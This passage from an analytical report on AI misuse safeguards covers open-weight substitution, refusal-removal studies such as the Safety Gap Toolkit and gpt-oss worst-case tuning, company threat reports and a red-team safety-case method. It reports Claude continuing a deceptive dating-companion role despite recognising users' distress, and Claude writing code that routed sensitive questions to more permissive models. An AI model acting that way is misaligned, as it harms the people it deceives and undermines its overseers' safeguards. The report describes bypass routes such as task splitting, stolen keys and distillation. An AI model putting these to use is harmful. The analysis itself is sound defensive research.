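Legitimate customers with routine work would lose little, since a modest model can learn to sort invoices or imitate a house style. Customers who need to fine-tune the strongest models would lose more. Youstra and colleagues mention a version of GPT-4o that, after training on expert demonstrations, got the best score of its time on a test of real software problems. In *When will supervised fine-tuning be available for Gemini 3.x models*, a business running its product on a tuned Gemini 2.5 Pro asked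 what it should move to before that model's shutdown in June 2026. Google didn't then offer tuning for any Gemini 3 model. It made tuning generally available four months after that date, and only for the Flash line.

The difficulty is that the rule denies both attackers and customers the advantage that the best closed models have over open ones. When that advantage is small, the rule does little to hinder customers or prevent misuse, and both effects grow as the advantage does. I don't expect one cut-off to suit every field, and a provider could reasonably allow more for customers it knows.

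Google already restricts the cybersecurity versions of its Gemini 4 models to approved customers. Vetting fine-tuning customers would also be less intrusive than vetting ordinary chat users, because a business that pays to train a model has usually told the provider who it is. As long as the best auditor misses about half of the attacks, it seems hard to justify letting anyone who signs up fine-tune a model that is far ahead of open models. It is much easier to defend giving access to a vetted hospital or engineering firm, with a person reviewing the flagged jobs.

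## Open-weight models as substitutes for a safeguarded model

The comparison with open-weight models applies to every bypass route, not only to fine-tuning. Let *p*(*C*) be the attacker's success rate with a closed model once its safeguards have failed, by whatever route, and let *p*(*O*), as before, be the rate with the best altered open-weight one. If the closed model is the better of the two, getting past its safeguards is worth

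*p*(*C*) − *p*(*O*)

This difference can support opposite conclusions about the safeguards, depending on its size. Suppose an attacker would succeed 60% of the time with the closed model and 58% with the free one. A bypass then adds only two points, so closing every route would prevent very little. If the free model reaches only 15%, the same bypass adds 45 points, and the safeguards prevent that increase. A refusal test of the closed model could give identical results in both cases. Brown's 2025 benchmark contained cases similar to both, depending on which free model the attacker had.

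The formula treats the models as alternatives, so it leaves out attackers who combine them and may find an open model useful even if it is a poor substitute. It also assumes that the attacker can run the best open model. The largest ones need expensive hardware or a company willing to host them, so *p*(*O*) is lower for someone with a home computer, though that disadvantage may not last long. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a collection of findings from a research group that tracks AI progress, includes an August 2025 estimate that models small enough for consumer graphics cards match frontier performance within a year.

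### How much a model's refusals hide

A refusal score for an open-weight model describes only the version that the developer published. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, measures the safety gap, which it defines as the difference in "effective dangerous capabilities" between a model as released and the same model without its safeguards.

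Ideally, they would ask realistic dangerous questions and check the answers against those of experts. They know of no such benchmark, and publishing one could be a security risk. They therefore multiply two things that are easier to measure:

effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance

Accuracy is the share of correct answers on WMDP, the mild multiple-choice test that Brown and colleagues used to write harder questions. Compliance is the share of openly dangerous requests that the model answers instead of refusing. The researchers generated 283 such requests about biological weapons, 312 about chemical weapons and 516 about cyberattacks.

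In the biology tests, Llama 3.1 405B, the largest Meta model in the study, had an accuracy of 0.85 as released and complied with 3% of the dangerous requests. Its score was therefore 0.85 × 0.03, or about 0.03. After the researchers trained it to comply, its accuracy was still 0.85 but its compliance was 80%, so its score was 0.85 × 0.80, or 0.68. The safety gap is the difference between the two scores, 0.65.

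The table repeats this calculation for the other Llama models, using the same way of removing the safeguards.

| Model | Accuracy after alteration | Compliance before | Compliance after | Score before | Score after | Safety gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.57 | 0.02 | 0.58 | 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.67 | 0.03 | 0.70 | 0.02 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.73 | 0.00 | 0.73 | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
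| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.82 | 0.39 | 0.81 | 0.32 | 0.66 | 0.34 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.78 | 0.15 | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.85 | 0.03 | 0.80 | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.65 |

Removing the safeguards hardly changed accuracy, so Meta's safety training had suppressed the use of this knowledge without erasing it. Open-ended answers to harmless trivia questions got worse, though, especially in the smaller models. A second removal method avoided most of that damage and raised compliance to 98% or more in the 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter models, but the researchers couldn't make it work on the largest one.

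A model's score after alteration is a better guide to danger than its safety gap, which is the difference between its scores before and after alteration. A model that never refused would have no gap. Scores after alteration rise steadily with model size, but the gap shrinks at 70 billion parameters because the two models of that size already complied with many dangerous requests as released. Dombrowski and colleagues nonetheless conclude that the gap widens as models get bigger. The smallest Qwen 2.5 model has a negative gap. It complied with 74% of the biology requests as released, and the extra training damaged it enough to lower its score from 0.38 to 0.23.

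Neither number measures misuse uplift, because both leave out what else the attacker could download. With the second removal method, Llama 3.3 70B scores 0.81 and Qwen2.5-72B scores 0.82. Each has a safety gap of about 0.65, but someone who already has one gains almost nothing on this measure by downloading the other.

The score is also a rough proxy for dangerous ability. It multiplies a model's accuracy on a quiz of background knowledge by how often it agrees to help, and a model that answers a dangerous request wrongly can still count as complying. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that the product may be too high if models are less accurate on the dangerous questions than on the mild ones. Random guessing also makes the differences between models look smaller. With the correction used earlier for GPT-5, the estimated share of biology questions answered correctly without guessing is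 about 43% for the 1-billion-parameter model and about 80% for the 405-billion-parameter model, a wider difference than the raw accuracies suggest.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

In August 2025, OpenAI needed to decide whether to release gpt-oss, its first major open-weight language model in years. An ordinary refusal test would have shown little about what a determined attacker could turn the model into. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues therefore made dangerous versions of gpt-oss-120b, the more capable of the two gpt-oss models, themselves (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025).

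In the researchers' threat model, the attacker has technical expertise, access to specialised data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch. The researchers first trained the model to stop refusing requests. They then trained one version further on biology, with access to a web browser, and another on capture-the-flag challenges, in which hackers search a deliberately vulnerable system for a hidden piece of text.

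The comparison models correspond roughly to the two terms in the substitution formula. DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking represented what an attacker could already download. For biology, a helpful-only version of OpenAI's o3 represented the most an attacker could get from a closed model by jailbreaking it or splitting up the task. OpenAI had rated o3 below its "High" level, at which a model can give novices meaningful help to create known biological threats.

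One biology test shows why the altered version was necessary. On long-form questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, the version meant for release scored zero because it refused to answer, while the altered version scored above the approximate expert baseline of 20%. The altered version remained below the experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols, even after training aimed at that weakness.

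The altered model did worse than o3 on every internal biology test except one, where it was one point better. It was generally the strongest of the open-weight models, though often by a small margin. Tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit concerned with biological risks, were less reassuring. On average, the altered model performed about as well as o3 on these tests, and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser.

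Extra training barely improved the cybersecurity results. None of the models, including o3, could complete any of the five simulated networks without hints. The altered version's score on professional-level challenges rose slightly, but the increase was within the margin of error. Most failures came from a general weakness at long tasks, with problems such as wasting time on slow commands or giving up too early. The researchers estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. An attacker searching public code for flaws might be able to make that many attempts, but someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live network probably couldn't.

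Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological capability to what was already available, without significantly advancing the frontier. This finding contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

OpenAI had an interest in that conclusion, but the study's design probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to its rivals. Nobody gave the other open-weight models the same training. Most of the gain in biology came from removing refusals and from browsing, and the rivals might well have benefited from both. The study therefore probably overstates the risk added by the release. It also understates how dangerous the other open models could have become.

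More importantly, a comparison with existing open models can miss risk that builds up over many releases, the "boiling frog" dynamic described earlier. Wallace and colleagues recognise this and ask developers to consider absolute as well as marginal risk.

### A benchmark for terrorist misuse

*AI Terrorism Blind Spot* (2026), by the London-based non-profit Tech Against Terrorism, covers a wider range of models. It presents the first results of a benchmark that includes 26 of the 151 terrorist uses of AI on the organisation's list. Testers examined 23 open-weight models, including two altered copies without safety training, and four closed models. They used almost 2,500 English prompts, each a single question with no follow-up or jailbreak attempt.

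The scoring separates full refusals from answers that begin with a refusal but then supply the content. It also records whether an answer gives usable help beyond what a web search would easily find. Models refused fully in 57% of cases, and in 15% they refused but then supplied the requested content. About a third of all responses gave usable help. Compliance ranged from 17% to 42% depending on the request's stated purpose, even though the technical content was identical.

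Whether a model was open or closed did not determine its rank. Anthropic's closed Claude and the open-weight Falcon3, from Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute, ranked safest, and a model from the Chinese company MiniMax was close behind. Two models from Mistral and the two altered models, which complied with 89% and 100% of the requests, ranked lowest.

Claude's and Falcon3's good results have very different implications for misuse. Claude's refusals continue to protect against users who can't get around them, because Anthropic controls the model, but anyone can download Falcon3 and train its refusals away. Falcon3's rank is therefore useful for predicting how the original version treats a casual user, but not very useful for predicting what a determined attacker could do with it. The average of 27 models is also irrelevant to such an attacker, who can choose the most willing one.

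The results don't show how much the closed models' refusals prevent. Those models had their safeguards on during the test, so their scores don't measure *p*(*C*), and an altered model that complies with every request may still give wrong answers. To estimate this, testers would have to compare the altered models' answers with those of an unrestricted closed model. The benchmark does show that refusal alone can't keep an attacker from getting an answer, because a model that will attempt one is already available.

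The organisation calls its results a conservative floor because real users can ask follow-up questions. That is right about how readily ordinary models comply, but the altered models were already close to full compliance, so better answers from them would matter much more than further attempts to make them comply.

### When the closed model improves its own substitute

So far, the substitution argument has assumed that *p*(*O*) doesn't depend on the closed model. Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs*, found that fine-tuning an open-weight model on harmless outputs from a safeguarded model can close about 40% of the gap between the open-weight model and an unrestricted frontier model on dangerous chemistry tasks. If the 45-point gap in the earlier example shrank by the same proportion, the closed model's refusals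 would protect only the remaining 27 points. Large-scale copying of a model's outputs could have a similar effect.

The study also found a weakness in a common way of measuring such gaps, which is to count how many expected technical keywords appear in an answer. The researchers had a model plant realistic errors in good answers, and keyword scoring lowered the score for only 10.5% of the errors. They developed an alternative in which a model compares an answer with reference answers, one part of the task at a time, and this caught 50.9%.

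Human experts then judged 120 pairs of answers from four of the eight tasks. The comparison method matched their preferences 88% of the time and keyword scoring 75%. Always choosing the longer answer matched them 72% of the time, so the keywords added very little. Keyword scoring also failed on published, expert-checked procedures for making harmless chemicals. These procedures contained about 40% of the expected keywords, roughly the same share as the weak model's answers, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers contained 82%.

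In chemistry, one wrong solvent can ruin an otherwise correct procedure. A grader that misses nine errors in ten can't reliably distinguish a working answer from one that only looks plausible, and the measured gap between two models could be too large or too small. The better grader still missed about half of the errors, so a small difference between an open and a closed model in this field deserves little confidence, whichever model it favours.

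### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

Researchers express the gap between open-weight and closed models as a capability lag, which is how much earlier a closed model reached the open-weight model's score. In the most recent estimate, dated 3 December 2026, the machine-learning author Sebastian Raschka put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed frontier and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind (*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, 2026).

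Estimates of the lag in cybersecurity are mostly longer. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported that lag for GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares models by the length of tasks they can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people, and finds a lag of about 4.4 months.

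| Estimate | Ability measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4–7 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks | About 4.4 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro |

These figures don't show the lag shrinking steadily. AISI found that the lag had narrowed on its cyber tests, but Epoch AI's general estimate rose from three months to four, and Epoch's later cyber estimate is at the upper end of AISI's range. The groups use different tests, so differences of a month or two may not reflect any real change. Two numbers from different rows of the table aren't enough to show that open models are rapidly catching up.

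How far open-weight models trail closed ones also depends on the kind of task. On 70 short cyber tasks, AISI found that Z.ai's earlier GLM-5.2 performed about as well as closed models released four months before it. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as a closed model released nearly seven months before it. AISI treats the second comparison as weaker evidence because it rests on fewer tests. AISI also can't tell whether a model that stalls lacks hacking skill or can't keep a long plan going. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model on cyber tasks when it was released, but significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models.

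Open-weight models may be better value for an attacker even before they match closed models in capability. AISI estimated that, at advertised prices, a long run on the simulated network cost about $85 with either of two closed Claude models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The DeepSeek model got less far, but an attacker could run it around 70 times for the price of one Claude run. On tasks that the cheaper model solves only occasionally, it might still give more successes per dollar.

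A lag in months also doesn't say how large the difference in ability is, because that depends on how fast the frontier is moving. If the length of task that closed models can handle doubles every *d* months and open models trail by *L* months, closed models can handle tasks longer by a factor of

2^(*L*/*d*)

Mozilla's figures of *L* = 4.4 and *d* = 5.5 give a factor of about 1.74. If the lag fell to three months but task length also came to double every three months, the factor would rise to 2. Open models would then be further behind in ability despite the shorter lag, and bypassing the newest closed model's safeguards would be worth more than before.

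Mozilla also estimates that open models' task length has been doubling every 3.9 months. If these trends continued, open models would overtake closed ones in about 11 months. The trends are a fairly weak basis for a forecast, particularly because AISI warns that its results don't predict whether open models will match the large jumps in cyber ability that closed models made in April 2026.

### What a shrinking lag would change

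If the difference in ability shrinks along with the lag, the argument that a bypass adds little becomes stronger. A jailbreak discovered six months after a model's release may then offer nothing that an open-weight model doesn't. Providers could relax some restrictions on older models and spare legitimate users many mistaken refusals. As with fine-tuning, they would need to compare models field by field. It would also make sense to keep monitoring, because attackers who use a hosted model leave records, unlike those who run a private copy.

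The safeguards on the newest models would protect a smaller lead for a shorter time, but that time may still be valuable. AISI describes the lag as a period in which defenders with access to the best closed models can prepare for attackers to gain similar abilities. The value of this time depends on how quickly the defenders can act. In four months, a software company may find and fix many flaws, while a hospital with old equipment may not even have replaced the affected machines.

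Defenders have already run out of time to prepare for some attacks. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users received the update. Restricting a closed model would do little to prevent these attacks. Shipping the fixes faster would help whichever model an attacker used.

A smaller gap also doesn't mean misuse is becoming less common. Suppose the closed model in the opening example improves from 60% to 62%, while the free model improves from 15% to 60%. The value of a bypass falls from 45 points to two, but an attacker who uses only the free model is now four times as likely to succeed. The provider could correctly report that its model adds very little risk, even though everyone is less safe than before.

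Wallace and colleagues expected in 2025 that even small open-weight models might reach OpenAI's "High" level if progress continued at a similar pace. They called for ways to stop users from training open models for dangerous tasks, and for more investment in defences against biological and cyber threats. Investing in defences seems more dependable, since they would still work if attackers found a way around the training restrictions.

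## Recorded misuse of Claude (Anthropic's threat reports, 2025 and 2026)

The experiments described so far measure what attackers could do on tasks that researchers chose. Much of the public evidence about real misuse comes from threat reports, in which AI companies describe misuse they have detected and stopped. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. They fall into seven areas: cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, fraud, biology, conventional weapons, and illicit distillation (covertly copying a model's abilities by training another model on its answers).

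The people in these cases split tasks, used many accounts and turned to other models alongside Claude. Anthropic describes no cases of anyone fine-tuning Claude, which is unsurprising, since customers have never been able to fine-tune its strongest models. Some attackers used access stolen from paying customers, a route that the experiments left out.

### Work split into harmless-looking pieces

The best-documented case of a split task is a spying campaign from September 2025, which Anthropic attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them. The group's software had Claude divide each attack into small technical jobs, each of which looked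 legitimate by itself, and hand them to other copies of Claude.

Here, the safeguarded model did the splitting itself, whereas the experiments by Jones and Brown used a weak model for it. The operators also lied to Claude about who they were and what the work was for, and Anthropic doesn't separate the effect of the lie from that of the splitting.

Anthropic estimates that Claude carried out 80% to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results. These figures measure labour saved, not misuse uplift. A well-funded state group could presumably have broken into some of the same organisations with its own staff, and this one relied mostly on standard open-source tools. Claude also created extra work by reporting passwords that did not work and "discoveries" that were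 already public.

The sustained activity eventually led Anthropic to detect the campaign, and it spent ten days mapping the operation and banning accounts. At its busiest, the campaign made several requests per second. Brown's simulated attacker sends far fewer requests and would leave much less activity to detect.

In an Iranian case, the actor used free accounts, registered under 16 single-user organisations, to build spying software and fake login pages aimed at people in Iran. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but Anthropic admits that its safeguards were less consistent when the actor split the work into ordinary web-development tasks across smaller sessions. Anthropic gives no refusal rate for the split tasks, so the comparison is rough and the size of the effect is unknown, but the direction matches the laboratory results. Claude helped build and test the tools,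 but Anthropic did not find the actor using it to run live attacks.

A weapons group in northern Yemen also divided its work so that no single session revealed its purpose. It was developing a guided rocket and longer-range missiles, and used Claude in place of software engineers to write guidance software. Anthropic blocked many of the requests, but not all. The group test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and returned to Claude within hours to find out why. Anthropic found the group during its own investigations into suspected weapons work and banned the accounts. By then, the group had built a simulation toolkit that runs offline, so the ban doesn't prevent the group from using it. The group already had hardware and some expertise, so Claude probably helped mainly by doing the work of engineers the group would otherwise have had to find.

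Some projects hardly need to be split up to look harmless. A Russian procurement manager used Claude to find intermediaries who could supply restricted goods, probably for government and defence customers. The work consisted of price enquiries, tender documents and supplier searches. Anthropic says such activity is particularly hard to identify because each request seems mundane.

### Many accounts, including stolen ones

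One person in rural Bangladesh used 29 Claude accounts to produce fake news supporting the Awami League, a party that lost power in 2024. A program requested the material in fixed batches of 15 headlines, three stories and 15 image descriptions. Anthropic found the operation through an internal investigation and counted at least 1,500 headlines and 300 false stories, which is about 100 batches, or an average of three or four per account. It saw no evidence that the resulting videos reached a wider audience, and it didn't estimate how much the person could have produced without AI.

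The operator used the accounts to get around limits and detection, not to hide the parts of a task as Sun's attacker does. Each batch contained complete false stories, so a monitor reading any one account could have recognised the misuse without linking it to the others.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a closer match to Sun's attacker. OpenAI banned a cluster of accounts whose Korean-speaking users were developing malware. Each account seemed to stick to one narrow job, such as configuring a private network or converting a browser extension. This may have been an attempt to hide the project, or the way a team divided its work. OpenAI still recognised the accounts as a cluster, so these users were less careful than the attacker in Sun's proof.

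A French-speaking activist hacker didn't need new accounts because they used Claude only through stolen API keys, which work like passwords for software. Over a month, the hacker attacked European political parties, media and think tanks, and got inside at least 14 of 42 targets. Anthropic notes that activity through a stolen key appears to come from the key's legitimate owner. This undermines one of the more promising defences in Sun's study, being stricter with unfamiliar users, because a thief with a regular customer's key looks familiar. Identity checks at sign-up wouldn't help much either, since the real customer would pass them.

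### Copying Claude through networks of false accounts

AI companies were behind the largest networks of accounts. Developers often use distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs, to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese developers of covertly distilling Claude, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

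The September report accuses seven Chinese developers and gives totals for five of them.

| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Accounts reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May–July | Over 151 million | More than 3,500 at the peak |
| Moonshot | May–July | Over 23 million | 5,380 in one network |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | No figure |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 273 in one ten-day operation |
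| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | More than 1,500 |

These add up to about 190 million exchanges, roughly twelve times the February total, although the periods differ too much for this to be a growth rate.

A limit on requests per account would have missed some of this traffic. Over ten days, Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude while those customers believed they were using Moonshot's Kimi model. Spread evenly over 5,380 accounts, that is fewer than six requests per account per day. Anthropic believes one of these customers had links to the Chinese military and was analysing surveillance footage of a single person. If so, that customer got help from Claude without seeking it or having a Claude account.

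Anthropic detects distillation mainly from patterns across accounts. For example, it found variations of a prompt asking for careful data analysis, which looks harmless on its own, arriving tens of thousands of times through hundreds of coordinated accounts. Copying a model takes a very large number of answers, and this repetition makes it detectable. Sun's attacker needed only a few requests per task, so Anthropic's success against distillation is little evidence that it could find such an attacker. Bans didn't always stop the copying. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 Alibaba accounts, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool.

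Distillation matters for other kinds of misuse because the copy may gain dangerous abilities but not Claude's safeguards. In the substitution formula, distillation can raise *p*(*O*), as in Kaunismaa's chemistry experiment. Anthropic says its research found that distillation can help a model gain dangerous biological or cyber abilities even when the copied exchanges contain little about those subjects. It published no figures with this claim, so the size of the effect is unclear.

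Anthropic also has an interest in the accusations, because it used the February findings to argue for chip export restrictions that would hold back its Chinese competitors. None of the three accused developers had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the story. Just Security reports that OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek to a US House committee, which offers some corroboration, although OpenAI also competes with DeepSeek.

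### Turning to another model

Zhipu's campaign shows an attacker choosing between models based on their safeguards. Zhipu's researchers first tried to collect cybersecurity answers from Claude Fable, Anthropic's most capable generally available model. According to Anthropic, they gave up because the safeguards made the results worse, then switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model, whose safeguards they considered weaker.

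In a similar case in May 2026, a filter blocked a request for Claude's help with a grant application. The proposed research would have altered the chikungunya virus to study its transmissibility and immune evasion. The blocked request led Anthropic to investigate, and it found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude from countries where the company offers no service. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days and later set up the platform to send sensitive biology questions to more permissive models. Claude wrote much of the code for this change after the operator described it as a fix for excessive refusals.

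Anthropic doesn't claim that the scientists in its biology cases intended harm, and this kind of research can also help develop vaccines. The filter worked as designed, but how much it reduced the risk depends on how useful the other models' answers were, which Anthropic doesn't estimate.

The safeguards seem to have made more difference in the case of a researcher studying how bird flu adapts to mammals. This person exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, but only with Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which belong to Anthropic's weakest class of models. Filters on the stronger models blocked the riskiest work. Anthropic judges that Claude's help was limited and mostly clerical. The filters were therefore useful, unless the researcher got better help from another company's model.

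ChatGPT's refusal to help apparently did not stop a smear campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked for help planning the campaign in mid-October 2025, shortly before Takaichi became prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but at the end of the month the user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign. The user's other reports described operations that used locally run Chinese models, so the refusal may have hindered the operators very little. The campaign achieved little. OpenAI found YouTube videos with single-digit views, and the campaign's most popular image on the art site Pixiv had 108.

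Other operators combine models because each does a different job. A Chinese studio ran more than 20 dating apps on which about three-quarters of the profiles were Claude posing as a person. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic counted more than 4,700 of these profiles and about 2.36 million messages in their conversations with at least 25,000 people. A second model suggested replies for hired workers, who also handled video calls, and a third produced profile pictures.

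The studio didn't need the other models to get around refusals, because Claude stayed in character in almost every conversation that Anthropic sampled. Claude's instructions looked like those of an ordinary companion app, and no single exchange revealed the deception or how the studio made money from it. In a few cases, including some where users disclosed serious illness or distress, Claude recognised the harm in its reasoning but continued anyway. Anthropic sees no new technique in the operation and thinks AI mainly allowed the studio to keep thousands of conversations going at once.

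### What a refusal test would have predicted

No published refusal test matches these operations exactly, so the predictions below are inferences from Claude's rules and its reported behaviour. The codes are Anthropic's names for the groups.

| Operation | Likely result of a refusal test | How useful the result would have been |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese espionage (GTG-1002) | Claude refuses to attack companies | Misleading, because the attackers asked for smaller jobs |
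| Iranian spying tools (GTG-30006) | Claude refuses about 90% of open requests | Accurate only for open requests |
| Yemeni missiles (GTG-87001) | Claude refuses open weapons requests | Partly accurate, since safeguards blocked many requests |
| Bangladeshi fake news (GTG-54006) | Claude refuses to write openly false political news | Probably misleading |
| Dating apps (GTG-15001) | Claude agrees to play a companion, which the rules allow | Irrelevant to the fraud |
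| Bird flu research | The strongest models refuse, and older ones help | Accurate if the test included the older models |
| Distillation | Claude answers ordinary questions | Irrelevant to the copying |

Better refusal training might have helped against the spying campaign, for example by making Claude more suspicious of unexplained technical jobs. It could do little about the dating apps or distillation without making Claude refuse ordinary role-play and questions. Stopping those operations depended on information about accounts, customers and patterns of use. Anthropic similarly argues that in advanced biology, a filter can't reliably identify a user's intent and the only safe approach is to limit access to trusted users.

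The Las Vegas bombing raised the same problem with far fewer requests. On 1 January 2025, a US soldier set off an explosion in a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel, injuring seven people. Police said he had asked ChatGPT about explosives, ammunition and fireworks. OpenAI said ChatGPT had provided publicly available information and warned against illegal activity. Hunters and hobbyists ask similar questions, so a refusal test could easily have counted answering them as correct. A monitor with access to his whole history might have flagged the combination, but it would probably also have flagged many harmless users. ChatGPT presumably gave him little extra help if the same information was easy to find elsewhere.

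### How far the company reports can be trusted

Threat reports contain only the misuse that somebody noticed. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* lists the company's sources as detection tools, its enforcement team, intelligence partners and public information. Anthropic then chose the most notable and novel cases for its September report and says that they aren't typical. Another Anthropic analysis is broader, covering 832 accounts banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, but it also leaves out everyone the company didn't catch.

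Suppose 100 attackers ask openly for malware and another 100 carefully split their tasks. If the company catches 80 of the open attackers and 10 of the careful ones, its files will contain eight times as many open attackers as careful ones, even though the two groups are the same size. The reports show that real attackers use these routes, but they can't show how often.

These reports provide even weaker evidence about uplift. Anthropic judges uplift by an operation's speed, scale and depth, while OpenAI asked in October 2025 whether attackers had gained abilities they couldn't have got elsewhere. OpenAI described a Russian-speaking malware developer whose direct requests were refused, and who then used several accounts to collect pieces of code that weren't malicious in themselves. It concluded that ChatGPT had provided no novel capability. If the same help saved the developer weeks of work,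 it could still count as uplift by Anthropic's definition. Neither company compared the attackers it reported with similar ones who had no access to AI.

People can also do most of the work in an operation that uses AI. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, describes a fake research centre that Russian operatives ran in Latin America. Much of its published material seems to have been original research by local employees, who apparently didn't know whom they were working for.

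Apart from one distillation case, none of the operations in the September report used Fable or the more restricted Mythos, Anthropic's most capable models. Strong safeguards may be one reason, as Zhipu's retreat from Fable suggests. But Fable 5 came out partway through the period, the general public can't use Mythos, and more careful attackers may have escaped notice. The near absence of cases is therefore only weak evidence that these models are hard to misuse.

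Anthropic benefits if readers believe that Claude is powerful and its safeguards work, so its admissions of failure are more convincing than its claims of success. Anthropic acknowledges, for example, that a user connected to Chinese policing overcame a refusal by asking again, and that Claude helped a state security office over many sessions without intervention. Outsiders have confirmed parts of the report. Microsoft had already described one of the Russian espionage group's methods, and journalists had documented a surveillance company's product in 2023. This evidence makes it more credible that Anthropic correctly described who the attackers were and what they did, but it doesn't show how much Claude helped them.

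## Estimating misuse risk for the whole service (Redwood Research and the UK AI Security Institute, 2025)

Threat reports cover attackers a company has already caught. Before offering a service, a developer also needs to estimate what everyone else could do with it, and safeguard tests don't directly measure that. A developer whose red team takes 30 hours to get past the filters still doesn't know whether that is long enough to deter someone trying to build a weapon. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) propose a way to estimate risk from such results. They came from Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, the UK AI Security Institute and other institutions. Their developer is hypothetical, so the numbers are examples, not measurements of a real service.

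Engineers already write safety cases in nuclear energy, aviation and railways. According to *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), Anthropic and Google DeepMind had expressed interest in writing them too, but nobody had a ready method for frontier AI.

### Five principles for testing safeguards

The method builds on five steps that AISI published in February 2025:

1. State what the safeguards must prevent, which attackers they must stop and what the developer is assuming. For example, a rule that users may not carry out cyberattacks becomes a requirement that the safeguards prevent them from doing so.
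2. List the safeguards in the deployed system, including those that control access and those that keep the others working.
3. Gather evidence that they work, for example from red teams, fixed sets of test requests or automated attacks. Outsiders should collect some of this evidence or check it.
4. Plan to repeat the assessment, because people find new jailbreaks after release.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are good enough, and write down why. AISI would like developers to show this justification to outside reviewers and publish it, with redactions if necessary.

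These steps cover much more than the model, but they don't establish how much protection is enough. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presents the safety case as a solution. If a developer can measure how well its safeguards work and set a threshold for a given level of risk, it can use the results to decide whether to deploy.

### Timing the red team

The developer first picks one pathway to harm, such as writing a computer virus. Experts then write harmful requests that represent what an attacker would ask at each stage. If some are too dangerous to show a red team, the developer can substitute safer ones, but has to show that its safeguards block the substitutes as thoroughly as the originals. The experts keep the requests secret from the people building the safeguards, who could otherwise tune the safeguards to the test.

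Red team members try to get these requests answered while the developer records how long they spend. They can reword a request, split it up, combine pieces of answers from several conversations, consult other AI models and look for jailbreaks online. They can also start with the easiest requests, which real attackers usually can't do. The developer grades each result from 0 to 1, where 1 means as helpful as an answer from the assistant without safeguards.

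The red team must be motivated to succeed, so Clymer and colleagues suggest paying contractors a bonus for finding weaknesses, dropping those who do much worse than the others, and not hiring anyone who owns shares in the company. A second group, the participants in a public bug bounty, earn money only for requests they get answered.

In the example, the developer updates its safeguards every 24 hours to block newly discovered jailbreaks. A real attacker might use only three answers a day, because the rest of the project takes time, while a red teamer could submit all the requests before the next update. The test service therefore also updates its safeguards after every three answered requests.

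Each red teamer's results form a curve of the number of requests answered against the time spent evading the safeguards. The developer combines these curves and extends them to estimate how long it would take to get a larger number of requests answered.

### Measuring the cost of a ban

If the developer actually banned red teamers, they would spend their time replacing accounts instead of looking for weaknesses. In the main evaluation, the developer therefore tells them when it would have banned them and adds a fixed amount of time to their score.

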